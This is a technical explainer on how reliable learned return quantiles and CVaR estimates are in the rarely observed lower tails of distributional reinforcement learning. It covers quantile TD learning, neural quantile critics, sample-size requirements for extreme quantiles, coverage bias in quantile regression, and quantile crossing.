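# How reliable are learned return quantiles in the rarely visited tails of a distribution?

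## What is a learned return quantile?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Classical algorithms estimate the average return, which is the total reward that will follow a given situation. Distributional reinforcement learning aims to estimate the whole probability distribution of the return. Many of its algorithms describe that distribution by a list of quantiles, values that the return falls at or below with given probabilities. A learned return quantile is one of these values, as estimated from the agent's experience.

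*An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2023) lists applications including stratospheric balloon navigation, robotic manipulation and simulated racing. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland, 2023) is the field's textbook. Part of the appeal is that an agent can act more cautiously. An agent that knows only averages cannot tell a safe course from one that usually goes well but occasionally ends in disaster, whereas an agent that knows the full distribution can compare the worst outcomes of each course and avoid the more dangerous one. Those worst outcomes are also the part of the distribution with the fewest observations.

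### The return and its lower tail

The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process. At every step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment responds with a reward R and a next state S′, both of which may be random. A policy is the agent's rule of action: for each state, a probability for every available action. Rewards further off count for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now enters the total with weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The total is the return:

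G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Two runs of the same policy from the same state usually give different returns, because actions, transitions and rewards can each be random. The return G is therefore a random variable. Its distribution function F(z) is the probability that G is at most z, and its quantile at level τ, written q(τ), is the smallest z for which F(z) is at least τ. Higher returns are better, so the dangerous outcomes are in the lower tail. In finance, the quantile is called value at risk, or VaR, usually with the sign flipped so that a loss is positive.

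Suppose that 99% of episodes (complete runs from start to finish) return 10 and the other 1% return −100. The mean is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9. The 0.5% quantile is −100 because it falls within the worst 1% of returns, and the 5% quantile is 10 because it falls outside them. The mean alone can't reveal the −100 returns, since a process that always returns 8.9 has the same mean. The 5% quantile can't reveal them either, since it equals the ordinary return.

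Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages over the worst cases where VaR only marks their edge. At level α it is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes, which equals the average of all the quantiles below α:

CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du

In the example, the worst 5% of episodes are the 1% that return −100 and another 4% that return 10. CVaR at 5% is therefore (0.01 × (−100) + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = −12.

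Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, argued for using this measure in banking, calling it expected shortfall and reversing its sign. They criticized VaR because it gives the smallest loss among the worst cases, however bad the rest are. They also warned against averaging every outcome at or below the quantile. That method works for a continuous distribution, but in the example every outcome is at or below the 5% quantile of 10, so it gives 8.9, the plain mean. The correct definition counts only as much of the probability at 10 as is needed to bring the total to 5%. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, proved that expected shortfall and CVaR are the same quantity, and that the average-of-quantiles formula holds for distributions with or without jumps.

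The table sets the example beside a process with the same mean and no risk, and beside one whose catastrophe is twice as large.

| | Always 8.9 | 1% at −100, else 10 | 1% at −200, else 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.9 | 8.9 | 7.9 |
| 0.5% quantile | 8.9 | −100 | −200 |
| 5% quantile (VaR) | 8.9 | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR at 5% | 8.9 | −12 | −32 |

### Fitting a quantile

To learn a mean from samples, one minimises the squared error. The corresponding loss for a quantile is the pinball loss, also called the quantile regression loss. For a guess v and an observed return z it is

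τ × (z − v) if z ≥ v, and (1 − τ) × (v − z) if z < v.

The quantile loss is an absolute error with unequal weights. At τ = 0.05, it weights each unit of overestimation 19 times as heavily as each unit of underestimation, so the best guess lies near the bottom of the distribution.

How far down follows from a short calculation. Raise v by a tiny amount ε. For every return above v the loss falls by τε, and for every return below v it rises by (1 − τ)ε. A share F(v) of returns lies below and a share 1 − F(v) above, so the expected loss changes by

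ε × [(1 − τ)F(v) − τ(1 − F(v))] = ε × [F(v) − τ].

Raising the guess v lowers the expected loss while F(v) is less than τ and increases it once F(v) exceeds τ. The expected loss is therefore lowest where F crosses τ, which is the τ-quantile. If F equals τ along a flat stretch, every point on that stretch minimises the loss. In the example, this occurs at exactly τ = 1%, where the stretch runs from −100 to 10.

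The training signal for the extreme quantile is weak even with the correct loss function. At τ = 0.5%, the expected loss has its minimum at −100, as it should, but the minimum is shallow. Between −100 and 10 the expected loss rises with slope 0.01 − 0.005 = 0.005, so a guess of 10, which misses the catastrophe, raises it by only 0.55. At τ = 5%, the slope over the same interval is −0.04, and a guess of −100 instead of 10 raises the expected loss by 4.4.

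The calculation also gives a learning rule. After each observed return, the estimate moves up by step × τ if the return was at or above it, and down by step × (1 − τ) if the return was below it. These movements cancel on average when a share τ of returns falls below the estimate.

### Learning from the next state's estimates

Waiting for complete returns is slow, and most reinforcement learning algorithms avoid it by means of a recursion. The return from here is the immediate reward plus γ times the return from the next state. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, write the version for distributions as

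G(s, a) =ᴰ R(s, a) + γ G(S′, A′),

where A′ is the action that the policy picks in S′ and the D above the equals sign stands for equality in distribution. In words: draw a reward and a next state, draw a return from the next state's distribution, discount it and add the reward, and the results of many such draws follow the distribution of returns from the present state and action. This is the distributional Bellman equation. A low return on the left can come from a bad reward now or from the bad tail of some later state.

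Quantile temporal-difference learning (QTD) turns the equation into an algorithm. Its tabular form stores m numbers for every state, θ₁(s) to θₘ(s), each representing 1/m of the probability. The number m is called the resolution. The i-th number should approximate the quantile at level τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2m), the midpoint of the i-th of m equal slices of probability. Dabney and colleagues chose midpoints because placing m equally weighted points at these quantiles gives the closest such approximation to the true distribution in 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the average gap between two quantile functions.

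When the agent passes from s to s′ with reward r, QTD forms m targets r + γθⱼ(s′), one for each number stored at the next state, and changes every number at s:

θᵢ(s) ← θᵢ(s) + step × (τᵢ − share of the m targets below θᵢ(s))

With a single target, the bracket is τᵢ when the target is at or above the estimate and −(1 − τᵢ) when it is below, as in the rule for complete returns. Training one estimate on another in this way is called bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical resampling method of the same name.

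In an example update with m = 4, γ = 0.5 and a step size of 0.4, the reward is 1 and the next state's quantile estimates are −20, 4, 8 and 12, so the targets are −9, 3, 5 and 7.

| Level τᵢ | Estimate before | Share of targets below it | Change | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | −5 | 1/4 | −0.05 | −5.05 |
| 37.5% | 2 | 1/4 | +0.05 | 2.05 |
| 62.5% | 8 | 4/4 | −0.15 | 7.85 |
| 87.5% | 9 | 4/4 | −0.05 | 8.95 |

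The lowest estimate fell even though nothing bad happened on this transition, because the next state's lowest estimate was −20. The update would have been the same whether or not −20 was accurate. Rowland and colleagues proved that QTD converges with probability 1 if its step sizes shrink suitably, though in general its limit only approximates the true quantiles.

Anyone implementing the method from the original papers should check the signs. Dabney and colleagues assign the two pinball weights to the wrong kinds of error in their prose, but their formula is correct. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (Rowland, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gives a correct update equation but reverses its inequality in the pseudocode.

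The update uses only the sign of each error, which protects the estimates from wild swings but makes the lowest ones slow to converge. In the 99%/1% example, if each episode is a single step, the targets are actual returns. An estimate at level 0.5% that starts from 0 with a step size of 1 then rises by 0.005 after each ordinary episode and falls by 0.995 after each catastrophe. The net drift is −0.005 per episode, so the estimate needs about 20,000 episodes, some 200 of them catastrophes, to reach −100. A catastrophe of −100,000 would lower it by the same 0.995. A larger step size would get the estimate there sooner but make it jump around more once it arrived. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* that the pull on an extreme quantile is weak but the noise in its updates is also smaller, and their error bound uses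 both facts.

### Quantile critics built from neural networks

A table is impractical when the states are, say, screen images from a video game, so the function that predicts returns, called the critic, is a neural network. The three best-known designs differ mainly in how they choose the quantile levels.

QR-DQN, which Dabney and colleagues introduced in the 2017 paper, keeps the midpoint levels fixed. The network outputs m numbers for each action, and their Atari experiments used m = 200. The lowest level is then 0.25%, and an event much rarer than that may not affect any output. One of their two variants uses the quantile Huber loss, which replaces the sharp corner of the pinball loss with a smooth curve near zero error. This smooths the gradient but can shift the minimiser away from the exact quantile.

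The implicit quantile network (IQN) takes the quantile level as an input. In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) draw new levels uniformly between 0 and 1 at each training update, feed each level to the network along with the state, and train the output with the smoothed pinball loss for that level. The trained network can then estimate the return quantile at any level, including 0.01%. Estimates that far into the tail may be inaccurate, because on average only one training level in ten thousand falls below 0.01% and the network otherwise generalises from higher levels.

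In the fully parameterised quantile function (FQF), the levels themselves are learned. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Fully Parameterized Quantile Function for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, add a second network that proposes how to divide the probability scale for each state and action. Their experiments use 32 slices. They train this network to minimise the 1-Wasserstein distance between the resulting staircase and the quantile function. Because the true quantile function is unknown, they use the critic's current estimate instead. If that estimate is flat where the real distribution has a rare catastrophe, the second network gets no signal to place more levels there.

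All three designs yield CVaR with almost no extra work. In QR-DQN, CVaR is the average of the lowest outputs, which are the lowest ten when m = 200 and α = 5%. A perfect critic for the 99%/1% example would have two outputs at −100 (levels 0.25% and 0.75%) and 198 at 10, so its lowest ten would average (2 × (−100) + 8 × 10)/10 = −12, which is the exact CVaR. In IQN, CVaR is the average of the outputs at levels sampled between 0 and α. In FQF, it is the average of the outputs below α, each weighted by the width of its slice. Some methods learn the distribution of costs instead of returns, so the worst outcomes are in the upper tail. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an IQN-type critic this way and samples levels from the upper tail of the cost.

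However, errors in the lowest outputs affect the CVaR more than the mean. Suppose the critic's two lowest outputs are −50 when they should be −100. The mean is too high by only 0.5 because it averages all 200 outputs, while the CVaR averages just the lowest ten, so it is too high by 10 and comes out at −2 instead of −12.

Much of the published evidence for quantile critics concerns average returns. QR-DQN and the standard IQN agent choose actions by the mean of the outputs, and their Atari results are game scores. In 2018, Dabney and colleagues tested IQN with a CVaR policy at level 10% on six Atari games. It scored higher than the standard agent on Asterix and Assault and somewhat lower on Q*bert and Space Invaders, but they again measured the average score and did not compare the lowest outputs with the true tail. The 2017 QR-DQN paper does compare learned distributions with 1,000 simulated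 episodes, using 32 quantiles in a small gridworld. This is a fair test of the overall shape, but only ten of those episodes represent the worst 1%.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The spread of a critic's quantiles describes how much the return itself varies, since some episodes go well and some badly. Dabney and colleagues call this intrinsic uncertainty, and more data will not reduce it. They call uncertainty about the estimate parametric uncertainty, which should shrink as data accumulate. The quantiles carry no information about parametric uncertainty, so their spread is not a margin of error, though it is easy to mistake for one.

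If the critic in the example trains on 100 episodes, the probability that none of them is a catastrophe is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Every output would then settle at 10. Read as a forecast, these quantiles would describe a return with no risk, and they would look the same as those of a critic trained on a million episodes of a process that really is riskless.

For estimates of the mean, Rowland, Tang and colleagues split the estimator's own error into the distance between the current estimates and the point to which QTD would eventually converge, and the distance between that point and the truth. More data reduce only the first distance. The same split applies to a tail quantile, but fewer observations are relevant to it. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Peng and Zhang, 2026) calls quantile methods a standard paradigm of the field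 but describes the understanding of their sampling variability as limited. An agent that acts on CVaR relies on the lowest few outputs, so it matters in practice how close these come to the true quantiles when only a handful of transitions have informed them.

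## How many observations does an extreme quantile need?

Sampling error is easiest to study without bootstrapping or a neural network. Suppose an agent runs the same policy from the same state N times and records N complete, independent returns. The estimate of the τ-quantile is the return in position Nτ, rounded up, when the returns are sorted from lowest to highest. This sample quantile also minimises the average pinball loss over the sample, so a critic trained to convergence on these returns alone would reach the same value.

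With N = 10,000 returns and τ = 0.1%, the estimate is the tenth-lowest return. On average, ten returns fall below the true quantile, but one sample may have only six there, which makes the estimate too high, and another may have fifteen, which makes it too low. The size of the error depends on how densely returns lie around the quantile.

### Three tails

The number of returns below the true quantile behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability τ. Its mean is Nτ and its variance is Nτ(1 − τ), so as a share of the sample its variance is τ(1 − τ)/N. Let f be the probability density of the return at the quantile. Moving the estimate by a small amount h changes the share below it by f × h, so dividing by f turns an error in the share into an error in the return:

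variance of the sample quantile ≈ τ(1 − τ) / (N f²)

*Extremal Quantile Regression* (Chernozhukov, 2005) treats a regression version of this formula as the conventional approximation and derives the one that replaces it far in the tail. Where the formula holds, it shows why some tails are harder to estimate than others. As τ approaches zero, the numerator shrinks, which reduces the error, but f usually shrinks too, which increases it.

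For returns distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, the density f equals 1 everywhere, so the standard deviation of the quantile estimate depends only on the numerator. With 10,000 episodes, it is 0.005 at the median and 0.0003 at the 0.1% level, so the extreme quantile is easier to estimate. This is because returns cannot fall below 0 and the lowest few observed returns lie close to that bound.

Suppose returns have an exponential lower tail with no lower bound, so that the probability of a return below −x is e^(−x). The τ-quantile is then ln τ, and the density there is τ. The standard deviation of the quantile estimated from N observations is therefore about 1/√(Nτ). For N = 10,000 and τ = 0.1%, the standard deviation is 0.32 and the quantile is −6.9.

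In a Pareto tail, the probability of a return below −x is x^(−1/ξ) for x of at least 1, where a larger tail index ξ means a heavier tail. The τ-quantile is q = −τ^(−ξ), and the density there is τ/(ξ|q|). With N observations, the standard deviation of the estimated quantile is about ξ|q|/√(Nτ), so the relative error is about ξ/√(Nτ). The table gives each quantile with its standard deviation for N = 10,000.

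| Level τ | Nτ | Uniform | Exponential | Pareto, ξ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.1 ± 0.003 | −2.3 ± 0.03 | −3.2 ± 0.05 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.01 ± 0.001 | −4.6 ± 0.10 | −10 ± 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.001 ± 0.0003 | −6.9 ± 0.32 | −32 ± 5 |

For the exponential and Pareto tails, N and τ affect the error almost entirely through their product Nτ, the expected tail count. For a Pareto tail, a million episodes give about the same relative accuracy at the 0.001% level as a thousand episodes give at the 1% level, because both samples have about ten observations in the tail. Estimating a Pareto quantile with ξ = 0.5 to within 5% requires a tail count of 100, which takes 10,000 episodes at the 1% level and a million at the 0.01% level. The lowest quantile of a QR-DQN critic with 200 quantiles is at level 0.25%, so estimating it to the same accuracy would take 40,000 returns for a single state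 and action.

### A catastrophe on the far side of a gap

In the running example, 1% of episodes return −100 and the rest return 10. No return falls between those values, so the density there is zero and the variance formula divides by zero. The quantile estimate is either exact or off by 110.

At exactly the 1% level, more data do not help. With 10,000 episodes, the estimate is the hundredth-lowest return, which is −100 if the sample has at least 100 catastrophes and 10 if it has fewer. Each happens about half the time, and this is still true with a million episodes. The quantile function jumps at 1%, and a sample quantile converges to the true one only where the quantile function is continuous (Gribkova, Wang and Zitikis, 2025, *Fundamentals of non-parametric statistical inference for integrated quantiles*).

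The sample quantile converges quickly at levels away from the jump. The 0.5% quantile is −100, and the sample quantile misses it only if fewer than half the expected number of catastrophes occur. The chance of that is 13% with 200 episodes, 3% with 1,000 and negligible with 10,000. Convergence is slower closer to the jump, so at the 0.9% level the sample quantile is still wrong about one time in seven with 10,000 episodes. If the probability of a catastrophe is unknown, we don't know whether the chosen level is near the jump.

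A density that is zero only at the quantile is a milder problem. *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) cites a 1952 result by Smirnov that the estimate still converges, but its limiting distribution is not normal and its rate depends on how flat the distribution function is at that point. If the function flattens like a cubic, an error of order 1/√N in the share of returns below the quantile becomes an error of order N^(−1/6) in the return. Halving the error in the return then takes 64 times as many episodes.

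Some confidence intervals, which the same paper credits to Scheffé and Tukey (1945), can be calculated without knowing the density. With N = 10,000 and τ = 0.1%, there is a probability of about 96% that between 5 and 17 returns fall below the true quantile. In that case, the quantile lies between the 5th-lowest and the 18th-lowest return. This holds for any continuous distribution, but the width of the interval depends on the tail. Typical endpoints are −7.6 and −6.3 for the exponential tail above, and −45 and −24 for the Pareto tail.

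### Intermediate and extreme order

The normal approximation behind "plus or minus one standard deviation" also needs a reasonable number of tail observations. If τ stays fixed while N grows, the expected tail count Nτ grows without limit, so a theory that fixes τ poorly describes a sample with ten tail observations. Chernozhukov therefore lets τ shrink as N grows and distinguishes two regimes. Under intermediate order, τ shrinks slowly enough that Nτ goes to infinity, and the estimate has a normal limit. Under extreme order, τ shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so Nτ approaches a finite number k and the limit is not normal.

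The extreme-order limit comes from a Poisson process, the standard model of points scattered at random along a line. A return's true level is the probability that a new return falls below it. Multiplied by N, the true levels of the lowest returns behave like random points whose spacings are exponentially distributed with mean 1. The k-th lowest return therefore has a true level of Γ/N, where Γ is the sum of k independent exponential variables with mean 1, and so has mean k and standard deviation √k. For k = 100, Γ is nearly symmetric and rarely far from 100 in relative terms, while for k = 1 it can easily be 0.1 or 3.

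*Extremal Quantile Regression* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji, 2017), an overview of later work on the subject, gives the resulting error for a Pareto-type tail as Γ^(−ξ) − k^(−ξ), in units of the quantile at level 1/N. For the Pareto tail in the table, with N = 10,000 and τ = 0.01%, k is 1 and the estimate is the lowest return in the sample. The true quantile is −100. The estimate has a median of −120 and falls between −58 and −441 in 90% of samples. Its variance is infinite, although the variance formula gives a standard deviation of 50.

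Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest trusting the normal approximation once the tail count reaches about 30, but their own simulation is a little less favourable to it. They drew samples of 200 observations from a Cauchy distribution, which is very heavy-tailed (ξ = 1), and simulated the sample quantile 10,000 times at each of three levels. The extreme-value approximation was more accurate than the normal one at tail counts of 5 and 40, and the two were comparable only at 60. For tail counts below 1, they warn that sample quantiles may be very inaccurate and recommend extrapolating from less extreme levels with a parametric tail.

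The statistical bootstrap, a common way to compute error bars, is inconsistent for extreme quantiles. It redraws N observations from the sample with replacement, recomputes the estimate and repeats. A redrawn sample can't contain a return worse than the worst one already observed, and it contains that one about 63% of the time, so most redrawn samples have the same minimum.

Chernozhukov and colleagues instead draw smaller subsamples and raise the quantile level to keep the expected number of observations in the tail the same. They used 91-day subsamples of 1,738 daily returns of Citigroup stock. About 17 observations are expected below the 1% quantile in the whole sample, and about as many below the 19% quantile in a subsample. For levels under 5%, confidence intervals based on the normal approximation were often narrower than those from subsampling, which suggests that the normal intervals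 understated the uncertainty.

These results allow some dependence between observations, provided that extreme events don't cluster. Extreme returns within one episode do cluster. If a robot falls at step 50, the returns from many of the preceding steps are all low. A critic that trains on every step therefore receives dozens of bad returns from one accident, but together they count as closer to one tail observation than to dozens.

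### When the sample has no catastrophe in it

If a catastrophe has probability p per episode, the chance that N independent episodes include none is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−Np). For p = 0.0001 and N = 10,000, this chance is 37%, the same as for 100 episodes of the running example, because the expected number of catastrophes is one in both cases.

Even if no catastrophe occurs in N episodes, we can put an upper limit on p, the probability of a catastrophe in one episode. The chance of seeing none in N episodes is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/N, since ln 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 episodes without a catastrophe, the limit is about 0.03%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million such episodes.

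The same 3 applies to the counting intervals. The lowest endpoint they can have is the lowest return in the sample, which lies above the true τ-quantile with probability e^(−Nτ). If Nτ is below 3, a 95% lower confidence limit therefore requires an assumption about the shape of the tail.

### The error of an empirical CVaR

The empirical CVaR at level α is the average of the lowest Nα returns from N episodes. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) separates the ordinary sampling error of CVaR from the error added by privacy protection. If all returns lie within a range of width B, the sampling error is at most of order B/√(Nα), and no estimator improves on this order for every such distribution. Changing one episode can move the estimate by up to B/(Nα). With the same data, lowering α from 10% to 0.1% therefore makes the error bound ten times as large and the maximum effect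 of one episode a hundred times as large.

In the running example, B is 110. With 1,000 episodes and α = 5%, the estimate averages the 50 lowest returns, so each additional catastrophe lowers it by 110/50 = 2.2. The number of catastrophes has a standard deviation of 3.1, which gives the estimate a standard deviation of 6.9, compared with a true CVaR of −12. The order-of-magnitude bound, 110/√50, is about 16.

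Observing no catastrophes constrains CVaR less than it constrains the probability of a catastrophe, because CVaR also depends on the catastrophe's size. After N episodes without a catastrophe, the upper limit on its probability is 3/N, so the true CVaR at level α may still lie below the observed one by up to 3B/(Nα), where B is the gap between the observed return and the catastrophic one. Suppose 10,000 episodes all returned 10 and a return of −10,000 is physically possible. The empirical CVaR at 1% is 10, but the data are compatible with a true value of −290.

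For continuous returns a sharper formula is available. The variance of the empirical CVaR is approximately

[v + (1 − α)(q − CVaR)²] / (Nα),

where q is the α-quantile and v is the variance of the returns below it. In the exponential tail, v and the squared difference both equal 1, so the standard deviation is about √(2/(Nα)). At a tail count of 10 that is 0.45, compared with 0.32 for the quantile alone. The average is noisier than the quantile because it also depends on how far the worst returns extend. In a Pareto tail with ξ of 0.5 or more, v is infinite and the formula no longer applies. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) treats heavy tails with an assumption that allows infinite variance: for some λ between 0 and 1, the average of the losses raised to the power 1 + λ is finite. Convergence is then slower than 1/√N.

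The empirical CVaR is also too optimistic on average. Gribkova and colleagues split the error of a tail average into a part that averages to zero over repeated samples and a remainder that always has the same sign. For the lower tail of returns, the remainder raises the estimate because the method averages the lowest returns in the sample, which are not always from the true tail. If the sample contains too few catastrophes, the average includes ordinary returns, which raise it, and if it contains too many, the average leaves out the surplus.

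In the running example, the effect is strongest when α = 1%, where the true CVaR is −100. With 1,000 episodes, the estimate is the average of the ten lowest returns. If the sample has ten or more catastrophes, the estimate is exactly −100. If it has six, the estimate is (6 × (−100) + 4 × 10)/10 = −56. The estimate can never be below −100, and on average it is about −86. Gribkova and colleagues note that the CVaR estimate, unlike the quantile estimate, converges even when α falls on a jump like this one. However, its error approaches a normal distribution only if the quantile function is continuous at α, so the usual symmetric error bars would be wrong here.

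### Sharing data between states

A critic almost never has thousands of returns from one state. It describes each state by a list of numbers, called features, and fits one function to the returns from all states. Sharing data this way reduces the returns needed per state, but the critic must then estimate many coefficients.

Chernozhukov and colleagues propose dividing the tail count, Nτ, by the number of features, d. If the features sort the states into d equal groups, each coefficient is the sample quantile of its own group, which has Nτ/d tail observations. In their experiments with continuous features, the normal approximation was adequate once Nτ/d reached 15 to 20. Chernozhukov's 2005 simulation had only 2.5 tail observations per coefficient, from 500 observations, a level of 2.5% and five coefficients, and the normal approximation missed both the asymmetry and the heavy tails of the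 actual errors. When the groups are unequal, the smaller ones have fewer than Nτ/d tail observations. For example, a million returns contain 1,000 tail observations at the 0.1% level, and a feature that applies to only 2% of the data has 20 of them.

More features bring bias as well as noise. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, studied quantile regression, which fits a linear function of the features by minimising the pinball loss. They gave the method favourable conditions: the true quantile really is linear, the features are Gaussian, the noise is independent of them and has a smooth density, and there are more observations than coefficients. The fitted quantile is still biased. Their result concerns upper quantiles and holds symmetrically for lower ones, where it reads

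share of new returns below the fitted τ-quantile ≈ τ + (1/2 − τ) × d/N.

A fraction τ of new returns should fall below a fitted τ-quantile. With ten observations per feature, however, about 14% of new returns fall below a fitted 10% quantile. For an agent, this under-coverage means that bad outcomes occur more often than the critic predicts. The approximation does not depend on the shape of the noise. Classical theory misses the bias because it holds the number of features d fixed as the number of observations N grows, so d/N goes to zero. Bai and colleagues instead let d and N grow in proportion.

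Errors in the coefficients cause the bias even when they are as likely to be positive as negative. Such an error makes the fitted quantile too high in some states and too low in others. In the lower tail the density rises towards the centre of the distribution, so raising the quantile adds more returns below it than lowering it by the same amount removes. With the exponential tail, if the fitted 1% quantile is 1 too high in half of the states and 1 too low in the other half, 2.7% of returns fall below it in the first half and 0.4% in the second, an average of 1.5%. Bai and colleagues proved that small coefficient errors have this effect for a broader class of distributions, at levels below 25% in the lower tail. An error in the intercept, the constant term of the fit, can raise or lower the share of returns below the quantile, depending on the noise, but in their linear model the coefficient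 errors always have the larger effect.

Sorting the states into d equal groups gives the same formula by simple arithmetic. Each group has n = N/d returns, and the estimate is the k-th lowest, where k is nτ rounded up. Rounding up adds 1/2 on average. On average, a share k/(n + 1) of new returns falls below the k-th lowest of n returns, so the expected share is (nτ + 1/2)/(n + 1), which is almost exactly τ + (1/2 − τ)/n.

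For small τ, the relative excess of bad outcomes is therefore about d/(2Nτ), or 1 divided by twice the number of tail observations per feature. The excess is under 2% with 30 tail observations per feature and 50% with one. With fewer than one, the formula underestimates the excess. For example, with ten returns per group and τ = 1%, it predicts that 5.9% of new returns will fall below the estimated quantile. Each group's estimate is its lowest return, however, and 1/11, or 9.1%, of new returns fall below that.

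The bias is worst when the model is flexible enough to fit every training point exactly. Bai and colleagues proved that in a linear model with symmetric noise and sufficiently more features than observations, gradient descent on the pinball loss produces a fit with close to 50% of new outcomes on either side, whatever the quantile level. A nominal 1% quantile from such a model is therefore effectively a median.

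### Correcting the coverage

In *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression* (November 2025), Gibbs, Cherian and Candès measured the bias and developed three corrections. In their opening simulation, they drew 300 observations from a linear model with Gaussian features and noise, fitted the 90% quantile, and counted how often new outcomes exceeded it, with a target of 10%. They repeated this 100 times for each number of features, with 2,000 test points each time. The last column below applies the formula of Bai and colleagues to the same settings.

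| Features d | d/N | Result of the simulation | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | On target | 10.1% |
| 15 | 0.05 | Visible bias | 12% |
| 30 | 0.1 | Visible bias | 14% |
| 90 | 0.3 | More than twice the target | 22% |

One remedy is to fit a more extreme level than the one wanted. Gibbs and colleagues choose that level using leave-one-out coverage, which means removing each observation in turn, refitting, and checking whether the removed outcome falls beyond the new fit. They select the level at which the share of such outcomes equals the target. Refitting for every observation would be slow, but one fit per candidate level is enough, because solving the regression also yields a dual variable for each observation. This variable lies between −(1 − τ) and τ, and its sign shows on which side of the refitted quantile the removed outcome would lie.

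In their simulations this worked up to d/N of about 0.1 and failed beyond it, even at the most extreme level possible. A counting argument explains the limit. In the lower tail, the most extreme fit lies at or below all N training returns and touches d + 1 of them. A new return falls below that fit only if it would be one of the d + 1 touching points in a sample of N + 1, which has a probability of about (d + 1)/(N + 1). No choice of level can bring the share of new returns below the fit under that value. A target of 10% is therefore out of reach once d/N exceeds roughly 0.1, and a target of 0.1% once it exceeds roughly 0.001. Both limits correspond to about one tail observation per feature.

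Gibbs and colleagues propose three methods to overcome this limit. The first uses ridge regularisation, which penalises large coefficients to make the fit less flexible, and tunes the penalty together with the level. The second sets the intercept by hand and refits the other coefficients around it, also with a penalty. The third adds the new case to the regression with a trial outcome and varies that outcome until the case's dual variable crosses a threshold estimated from the training data. This method has no penalty but needs much more computation per prediction. In simulations with 200 observations, all three kept the miss rate close to 10% regardless of the number of features.

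They also did so on two real data sets. The one on crime rates had up to 99 features and 400 training examples, and the one on the sharing of news articles had up to 55 features and 200 examples. Ordinary quantile regression fell further short as the number of features grew.

The corrections fix the average miss rate, but they do not add tail observations. At the 10% level, about 30 of 300 observations fall beyond the quantile, which is enough for tuning. At the 0.1% level the expected number is 0.3, and the leave-one-out share can't distinguish a good fit from a bad one. The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases. A critic could meet it while overestimating the tail in dangerous states and underestimating it in safe ones, and an agent that compares states would still choose badly.

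### From linear models to neural critics

Bai and colleagues also trained neural networks with two hidden layers on real regression data, using the pinball loss at the 90% level. The table shows the percentage of test outcomes above the fitted quantile, which should be 10. For the last column, they trained only the output layer, on top of random features.

| Data set | Training examples | Linear | Network, width 64 | Network, width 512 | Width 512, output layer only |
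|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates | 1,599 | 11 | 24 | 37 | 12 |
| School achievement | 1,728 | 11 | 17 | 30 | 12 |
| Bicycle rentals | 8,708 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| Medical spending (panel 19) | 12,628 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 11 |

Every network in the table is also biased in this direction, and wider networks are more biased. This is consistent with the explanation from coefficient errors, which requires only that the fitted quantile be too high in some places and too low in others, in a region where the density slopes. The true quantile function of these data is unknown, so some of the shortfall may have other causes.

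The linear formula doesn't reliably predict the size of the bias in a network, which has no obvious equivalent of d. Substituting the number of trained weights gives wrong answers. With only the output layer trained, the wide network has 512 adjustable weights besides the intercept, and on the 1,599 crime examples the formula predicts a miss rate of 23%, almost twice the measured 12%. The random features may overlap so much that far fewer than 512 directions matter, or training may have stopped before reaching the minimum of the loss. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

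The role of the tail count has firmer support. Yoshida (2019), in *Nonparametric smoothing for extremal quantile regression with heavy tailed distributions*, replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, for data with a single feature and a Pareto-type tail. At intermediate order, the estimate again has a normal limit. Its relative variance is one over the tail count, multiplied by a factor that grows as the smoothing penalty weakens and the curve becomes more flexible. At extreme order, Yoshida also extrapolates from a less extreme level. A neural critic is a flexible curve in many dimensions, so its tail error should depend on the tail count and on some measure of flexibility, but this is a conjecture. Bai and colleagues leave the theory of non-linear quantile regression to future work, and Gibbs and colleagues assume a linear model with Gaussian features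 in their proofs.

Reinforcement learning also differs from these settings because the policy changes during training, so older returns come from a different distribution. Most critics learn from their own estimates at the next state, which requires separate theorems. The network experiments of Bai and colleagues go no further than a 5% tail, but the lowest output of a critic with 200 quantiles is at 0.25%, and the same data contain one-twentieth as many observations in that tail.

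## Why do learned quantiles cross, and does preventing it make the tail accurate?

A critic's quantiles can cross, meaning that its output at a lower level exceeds its output at a higher one. For example, it might put the 10% quantile at −4 and the 30% quantile at −9. No real distribution has such quantiles, and neither does any sample, because the fifth-lowest return is never above the tenth-lowest. Several critics published since 2020 prevent crossing by design.

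### Where crossings come from

Each output has its own pinball loss, and the sum of these losses has no term that keeps the outputs in order. Suppose a single target in QTD falls between the estimates at levels τᵢ and τᵢ₊₁. The update moves the lower estimate up by step × τᵢ and the upper one down by step × (1 − τᵢ₊₁), so the gap shrinks by step × (1 − 1/m). If the gap was smaller than that, the estimates cross.

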